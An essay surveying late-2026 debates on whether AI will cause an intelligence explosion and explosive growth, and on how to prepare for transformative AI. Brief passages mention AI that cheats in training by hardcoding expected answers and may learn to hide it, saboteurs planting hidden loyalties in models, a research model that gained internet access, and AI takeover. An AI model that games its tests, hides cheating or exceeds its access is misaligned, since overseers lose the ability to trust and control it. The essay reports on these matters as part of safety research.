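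In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. The same month, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that none was imminent. He estimated that the feedback loop, in which improvements in AI lead to further improvements, would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop were five times too weak, for example, a 1% improvement would lead to a further 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on. The gains would soon die away, for a total improvement of 1.25%.

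*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of research. Diminishing returns meant that each gain in ability would speed up research less, and that going faster would take exponentially more money and computing power. AI progress also showed no sign yet of accelerating.

Naam's last point soon looked much weaker, because in November METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed most of the increase to AI. Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss, because Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Much of the work done by better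 AI may therefore only maintain the existing pace. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists maintaining the pace as one possible result of automating AI research, along with a singularity, a permanently faster trend and a single boost.

Dwarkesh Patel defends the loop by comparing AI research to mathematics. In both, a computer can check many of the answers, so AI can practise thousands of times, and much of the progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. AI went from struggling with arithmetic to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years, and he expects something similar in AI research. The comparison is a good reason to think AI will become an excellent AI researcher. But how much an excellent researcher can still find depends on r and on the supply of computers, and progress in mathematics is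 little evidence about either.

Two researchers at METR (2026) complain that people mean different things by "recursive self-improvement", which also makes the dispute harder to follow. In a weak sense, AI has been improving itself since programmers began using it to write AI software. Naam accepts that, and so does Lambert (2026). In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert says he thinks self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he might be doing so too, and that everyone needs better data.

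### Machines that build factories

New designs change the physical world only when somebody builds them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an industrial explosion in which robots replace human workers, so the number of workers no longer limits how much output grows when machines are added. Robots would extract materials, assemble more robots, and build power stations and chip factories. The chips would run the AI that controlled the robots.

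Robots are not ready for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. They think hardware is less of a problem than control, since a surgical robot with a human operator can peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane, and better AI should improve control. Mass production could lower the cost of robots. Solar panels, for example, have become more than 200 times cheaper since 1976 while total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen by roughly a quarter with each doubling of capacity.

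They estimate that, at current speeds of building factories and robots, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. Physics allows even faster growth, since some organisms double in days or weeks. Energy wouldn't stop the growth early, because people use only about 0.01% as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. Solar panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could increase the energy supply a hundredfold. If industry doubled every year, it would be using all of that within seven years.

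Karnofsky's reply lacked this argument, which is also the most speculative part of the case for speed. Software can copy itself in seconds, but a robot factory needs land, permits, ore and several thousand kinds of part. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start, with AI managing human builders. Nobody knows how long that stage would last, and the first few doublings would be the slowest.

### Why growth might stay below 10%

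In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas agree that AI's abilities are exploding, but they think growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

They advise people to think first about how rich they expect the world to be, and then about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7% a year, which would already be remarkable for a rich country. One that grows tenfold averages 16.6% a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times its present size after 30 years. A slow start makes high totals harder to reach. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it must average about 6.1% over the next ten for the economy to double on time.

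This is good protection against careless forecasts, but it shows only that double-digit growth would be astonishing. Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules it out. Once machines can replace workers, even a textbook model with harmless-looking numbers explodes. They argue that such models quietly assume five things:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes.
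- Somebody can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second assumption may be the least obvious. As a product gets cheaper, people often spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further improvements add less to growth. Suppose half of all spending goes on automated goods, where productivity rises by 30% a year, and half on things like nursing and live music, where it rises by 1%. The economy then grows by about 15.5% a year. If the share spent on automated goods falls to a tenth, growth drops to 3.9%, even though productivity in those goods still rises by 30% a year.

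Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who first described it with the example of a string quartet. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, says that if farms became twice as productive tomorrow, a rich country's GDP would barely change, because farming is now such a small part of it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find a similar pattern across American industries. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people on individual tasks, but the tasks that machines do badly limit the overall gain.

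The third assumption is about demand. Rungcharoenkitkul argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026) that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market would shrink, and AI companies might earn too little from it to keep innovating. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle adds that economists study how AI could raise productivity but seldom ask what people would want the extra output for.

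These problems are serious for a forecast of GDP, but less so for Karnofsky's argument. Governments competing for military power, or companies that want more computers, could pay for factories that build factories even if households bought very little. His argument also depends on the technology existing, which it could do without taking up a large share of spending.

Epoch AI's economic model gives a very different result. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year once AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, because a bottleneck limits the total increase in output, not how fast the increase comes. If machines instantly did 30% of the work and people moved to the rest, output could rise by about 43%. Spread over two years, that is growth of nearly 20% a year, and spread over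 twenty it is less than 2%. Growth in the 2030s therefore depends heavily on how quickly businesses adopt AI, which is the subject of Moll and Imas's first assumption.

They say that all five assumptions must hold. If each had an independent 60% chance, all five would hold only about 8% of the time. But the assumptions are linked, because AI good enough to automate research would also help to automate jobs elsewhere that are hard to automate now. The chance that all five hold is therefore higher than you would get by multiplying their separate chances.

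Moll and Imas have bet that real American GDP per person won't grow by 15% in any year through 2033. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), so a recovery from a deep slump can't decide it. The economist Arnold Kling reads the terms as odds of four to one against such growth. At those odds, anyone who thinks it has more than a 20% chance would expect to profit by taking the other side.

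### Forty years to redesign a factory

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who coined the phrase "AI as normal technology", give the most developed reason to expect slow adoption. They still expect AI to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, which meets the definition of transformative AI, but think the transformation will take decades.

In his keynote at a 2026 machine-learning conference, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan divided the process into four stages. Researchers improve AI's abilities, companies turn these into products, early users try them, and then organisations reorganise around the technology. He thinks the last stage is by far the slowest and has hardly begun, even in software.

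Electricity is his main example. Factories once had a single large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. They took about 40 years to realise that they could send power wherever they wanted it, lay out the factory as an assembly line, and change how they hired and trained workers.

Software companies already show a smaller version of the problem. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. Making coding instant would therefore increase output by at most half. He also found that AI agents had become far more capable over two years but only five to ten percentage points more reliable. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful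 if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but much less so if its failures are unpredictable.

When Anthropic published its figures on automated AI research in September, Narayanan predicted that even fully automating the tasks in most office jobs would cause no sudden change. People would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to describe and so hard to hand over. He added that researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas. That would make a million AI researchers less useful than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume.

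Narayanan said in the keynote that AI seemed nowhere near the great creative leaps of science, but within months it had solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics. His argument about adaptation still holds, because it concerns organisations and doesn't depend on AI's limits. The comparison with electricity has a weakness, because capable AI could at least help redesign a workplace around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do. New companies built around AI from the start could also replace old ones that haven't adapted. That might shorten the 40 years a good deal, although laws, customers' trust and the construction of buildings would still limit how fast this happens.

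### The economy in late 2026

So far the statistics look much more like the start of a slow transition than an explosion. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. He took this as a sign that investment in AI was beginning to pay off, but wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. In the second quarter of 2026 the American economy grew at an annual rate of 1.5%, below the 2.1% forecasters had expected, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026).

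Businesses reported a similar gap between use and results. In a survey of 6,000 executives by Nick Bloom and colleagues, which Princeton (2026) summarises, about 70% of firms used AI, but the executives saw little effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three. The executives who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week, so the small effects may reflect how little they used it as much as the limits of what it can do.

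GDP can overstate or understate AI's economic effect. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that statisticians count the huge spending on data centres immediately, which can exaggerate AI's contribution, but may miss gains that spread to other industries. In work described in Import AI, economists estimated that the US AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025, under 1% of the economy, but that its output, adjusted for quality, was growing by about 2,600% a year. Both figures can be right, because a 27-fold increase in output adds very little to GDP when prices fall almost as fast as output rises.

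Kevin Warsh, chairman of America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, said on 16 November that AI might differ from earlier technologies because it could "supercharge idea generation". In that case, he said, growth could stay well above its long-run average. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, notes that he also spent more time on the dangers than in earlier speeches.

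Warsh described three scenarios, which were illustrations and not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best, growth rises and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In the second, growth also rises but automation leaves many people unemployed. In the third, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. His remarks show that a central bank now takes Karnofsky's mechanism, in which machines produce more ideas, seriously enough to plan for it. But growth "above its long-run average" could mean 3%, far below the 30% meant by explosive growth.

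Forecasts vary even more widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of about 0.5% to output over a decade, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects growth of 10–20% a year. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Cunningham (2025) describes a model by Korinek and Suh in which automating all work within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year. Korinek and colleagues asked American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers implied that it would raise GDP by 8% by 2030.

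### The 2030s and 2100

Most of this disagreement is about the next 10 or 20 years. Moll and Imas say they aren't arguing about the economy of 2080 or 2100. If adapting to AI took as long as adapting to electricity did, it would be largely complete by the late 2060s. If growth of 4.5% a year somehow lasted until 2100, the economy would be about 26 times its present size, compared with a little over four times at 2%.

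In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Economists who reject explosive growth in the 2030s often agree about where AI is heading. Noah Smith doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happened in 2027.

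Smith is largely right when the claim covers a whole century, since a transformation in the 2050s would count as much as one in the 2030s. But speed still matters, because slower change would give people more chances to notice and correct mistakes, and would make humans less likely to lose their place soon after AI learns to do research. Karnofsky put the chance of such a loss at 50% or more, and anyone persuaded by Narayanan should probably lower that estimate.

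Some of the disagreement also affects what could happen by 2100. Suppose AI that can do all kinds of research arrives in 2040. If it made progress three times as fast, the remaining 60 years would bring about 180 years' worth at today's pace, and if it made progress ten times as fast, they would bring 600 years' worth. On the view Karnofsky called "conservative", people might need 500 years at the ordinary pace before they could settle the galaxy. To fit that into 60 years, progress would have to be a little over eight times as fast, which by Amdahl's law is possible only if no more than about 12% of research stays at today's pace. Nobody has measured that share for science as a whole, and it could change as robots improve.

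## 2021 to 2026: what preparing for radical change involves

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should prepare for rapid AI progress without waiting to be sure of it. It compares this to insuring a house. Most houses don't burn down, but owners insure them because a fire would ruin them and they can't buy cover once it has started. The case is stronger if some preparations take years, and if so few people have started that the most useful work is still undone.

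### What a moderate probability can justify

Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it does, a 10% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that a $10 billion programme of preparation would cut that 10% to 9.9%. These figures are invented to show how the argument works.

1. The programme prevents the disaster with probability 0.2 × 0.001, or one in 5,000.
2. About eight billion people are alive, so the programme saves 1.6 million lives on average.
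3. Each life therefore costs $6,250.

American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so this would be a bargain even for someone who cares only about people alive today. If the chance of transformative AI were 1% instead of 20%, the cost would still be only $125,000 per life saved.

The example assumes that the programme helps. Suppose instead that it might do equal harm, by raising the 10% to 10.1%.

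| Chance that the programme helps | Lives saved on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 million | $6,250 |
| 90% | 1.28 million | $7,800 |
| 60% | 320,000 | $31,000 |
| 51% | 32,000 | $310,000 |
| 50% | none | no benefit |
| 49% | −32,000 | net harm |

By the regulators' standard, the programme is worth its cost if its chance of helping is above about 50.03%. But nobody can reliably tell a 51% chance of helping from a 49% chance, and at 49% the programme leads to a net loss of 32,000 lives on average. Counting future generations doesn't remove the problem, because it increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. Finding out which actions work would help more. If research raised the chance of helping from 51% to 60%, the same programme would do ten times as much good.

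### The call to vigilance

*How to make the best of the most important century?*, from the Cold Takes series Karnofsky finished in 2021, describes two views of AI that often recommend opposite actions. On the "caution" view, the main danger is haste. Developers might build misaligned AI by accident, or rival powers might race to copy their populations and expand into space. Its supporters want to discourage investment in AI and improve relations between countries. On the "competition" view, what matters most is who builds transformative AI first, so people should help the governments and companies they trust to move faster.

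Karnofsky took both views seriously but feared that people would overrate competition, because helping the good side win is exciting and often pays well, and because people tend to be overconfident about which side is good. The choice between the views also depends on how hard it is to align AI, and specialists disagreed sharply about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%.

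He recommended a few things that still looked good to him on either view: research on alignment and on which actions would help, efforts to make governments more thoughtful and inclusive, and getting more people who took the subject seriously into AI companies and public office. He didn't think even a trillion dollars would solve the problem, because too few people understood it well enough to know how to spend the money.

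In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky therefore asked readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He advised them to take any clearly helpful action they could find and otherwise prepare by learning about AI and policy, moving their careers closer to the subject and meeting others who cared about it. He also posted a form where they could describe their skills, so that he could find them when a suitable job came up. This was sensible advice for people who couldn't tell which actions would help, but he named no event that would show them it was time to act.

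### From waiting to working

Karnofsky's advice became more specific as the field grew. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes, says that people can usually help most through a full-time job. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described four kinds of useful work: alignment research, standards for testing and monitoring AI, running a successful but careful AI company, and information security. In January 2024, he wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that concrete opportunities had been hard to point to two years earlier, but this was changing.

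By July 2025 he thought it had changed completely. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists 39 projects he would like to see. It changed mainly because researchers now have AI capable enough to experiment on. For example, AI trained by trial and error sometimes cheats, perhaps by writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of working them out. Telling the AI during training that cheating is fine, then telling it the opposite once people start using it, seems to reduce the problem. Researchers can measure whether it cheats less, although they must check that it hasn't just learned to hide the cheating.

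Information security is another example. Suppose ten companies have equally capable AI. If one makes its AI impossible to steal, thieves can still target the other nine, so the protection achieves little until nearly every company has it. But if one company stops saboteurs from planting hidden loyalties in its AI, people have one more system they can trust. Karnofsky had long stressed theft, but was now considering putting more emphasis on sabotage.

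In 2025 he joined Anthropic. His wife is its president and a co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and he accepts that nobody would see him as independent wherever he worked. He argues that a leading AI company can invent cheap safety measures for others to copy, attract staff by being responsible, and tell the world what its systems do. He also thinks many AI companies don't want to leave the race or slow down, so progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from them.

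In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Karnofsky led the work, and Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

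*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month. Karnofsky has suggested that a few months of work by human-level AI could amount to millions of person-years, so even a month might be worth having. But people would have to trust the AI to do this research before the research had established whether they could trust it.

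### Problems that aligned AI would not solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that preparing for superintelligence involves more than alignment. Many people who expect superintelligence disagree, because they think misaligned AI would take over regardless of other preparations, and aligned AI could solve the remaining problems. The other challenges MacAskill and Moorhouse list include new weapons, such as drones so small that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. They also list leaders with loyal machine armies, AI that is very good at arguing for falsehoods, and countries that get ahead by ignoring safety. Their list includes opportunities too, such as AI that could broker agreements between rivals.

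Rapid change would leave people less time to deal with each of these. If the last century's events had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the negotiators would have taken a much riskier course if they'd had only a day to decide.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, and they would leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later. They give several reasons why other work can't wait:

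- A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. People could use AI to seize a country before AI was able to seize one by itself, and the more capable AI that came later would then obey them.
- Some institutions are slow however good their advisers are. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years.
- Early rules can last. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later.
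- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

To see how such a bargain could work, suppose two equally matched countries each have a 50% chance of winning all the world's resources, and each values a share of them at the square root of that share. Without a deal, each country's prospects are worth 0.5. If they agree that the winner will leave the loser 20%, each country's prospects are worth 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.67. Both gain by agreeing in advance, but the winner would later do better to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises binding would be very hard.

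### Power, digital minds and space

To keep power from becoming too concentrated, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. They also propose keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties and having developers design it to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones. Limiting the concentration of power can conflict with preventing misaligned AI, because a single AI project would face less pressure to cut corners on safety but would concentrate power more.

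They also want AI researchers to form a union that could refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would have to do this soon, before AI could do their jobs and they lost their influence. For everyone else, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Karnofsky's call to vigilance lacked such a sign. Anthropic's 26% estimate for August 2026 suggests that one could come soon, though the estimate includes work that people supervised.

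They think the most urgent job on digital minds is to work out which rights would be desirable. Possibilities include the right to own property and make contracts, and the right to leave a situation permanently, which would stop an owner from reloading a saved copy of a mind that had objected to being there. Voting rights are harder to settle, because if every copy had a vote, the minds that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the political power. Rights might give AI a peaceful way to pursue its goals, but they might also make a takeover easier. Karnofsky would start with smaller steps, such as asking AI systems about their preferences and letting them end conversations. He doubts that we will ever know much more than we do now about whether they are conscious.

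MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restricting claims on asteroids and other resources in space, perhaps once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. They would allow missions beyond the solar system only with broad international consent. Countries would give up little by agreeing now, since none is ready to settle another star. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A country that became far stronger than the rest could break the rules, but a clear breach would give the others a reason to intervene while they still could.

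They also consider ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Testing requirements might do this, and so might one group of countries having a large enough lead to take its time. They suggest speeding up progress now as well, which would leave less room for a sudden leap later. Someone who takes the caution view could reasonably object that this would also leave less time for everything else on the list.

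### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, they must publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

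These laws mainly address near-term safety. They could affect the long-run future if they helped prevent an AI takeover, or if later governments built on them, but they are slow and weak compared with the change that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. If research ran ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much progress as 150 days do now. The first Illinois audits would come after 2027, the year Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company covered by the New York law.

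A federal law could also override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had announced a two-week pause of some training in August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures also address near-term safety. The pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly, but they don't show that its competitors would join a longer stop.

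Talks between the United States and China are more obviously relevant to the long-run future, since rivals can't agree to share power without talking. In September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, after meeting President Xi, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. An incident channel could help prevent an accidental war, but the two countries have announced nothing like a promise to share power after one of them wins. None of the laws, pauses or talks settles how people should treat digital minds or who may claim other star systems.

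### Whether acting on the argument would help

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who works in AI safety, said that a typical project in the field has only slightly more than a 50% chance of improving the next several billion years. Alignment research could fail after drawing people away from a better method, or it could succeed and give a tyrant obedient machines. His interviewer, Wiblin, thought the odds for some kinds of work were more like 60 to 40 over the next 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky broadly agreed that such odds were more reasonable over a shorter period. This is a good reason to choose projects mainly for their effects on people who will live through the change.

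Wiblin also found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If each project were equally important and had an independent 51% chance of helping rather than harming, there would be a 74% chance that most of 1,001 projects would help, and a 98% chance with 10,001 projects. But real projects aren't independent, because many of the people involved share theories and funders. If a shared theory is wrong, thousands of projects can fail in the same way.

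Preparing also takes people and money away from work on harms that exist now. Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because it is so hard to tell whether the work helps. He says people who want a smaller but more dependable benefit might choose global poverty or farm animal welfare instead. Some preparation, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would help with present harms even if AI never transforms the world. Drafting rules for other star systems does nothing for anyone suffering today, but it needs only a few specialists, so it takes little from other causes.

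Warnings can make matters worse. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines someone telling a friend that AI will be both powerful and dangerous, but the friend accepts only the first part and sets out to help the right country build it as fast as possible. Telling governments that whoever reaches the stars first may get to keep them could likewise encourage a race instead of a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse still want more leaders to understand what may be coming, because those who don't will have no plans when it does. By 2025 the companies were already racing, so further alarm may not speed them up much. But Karnofsky also doubted that more public discussion was doing much to reduce the risk. Giving particular officials specific advice seems more useful than spreading general alarm.

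General resilience might be a better policy than preparing for particular events. Karnofsky's *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* considers the view that AI will only bring us to the same future sooner, so people should keep working for a better society and deal with new problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a slow transformation, also favour resilience. Karnofsky rejects the view but thinks it is a good starting point, and he doubts that anyone can design policies today that will still help after radical change. For example, governments might find it no easier to introduce a basic income now than during mass unemployment.

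MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour measures that would help in many different futures, such as letting civil servants use the best AI and building systems to detect new diseases. But resilience depends on being able to recover, as a country can by retraining workers who have lost their jobs to AI. It offers little protection against permanent mistakes, such as letting a ruler acquire an army of loyal machines, after which voters couldn't remove that ruler.
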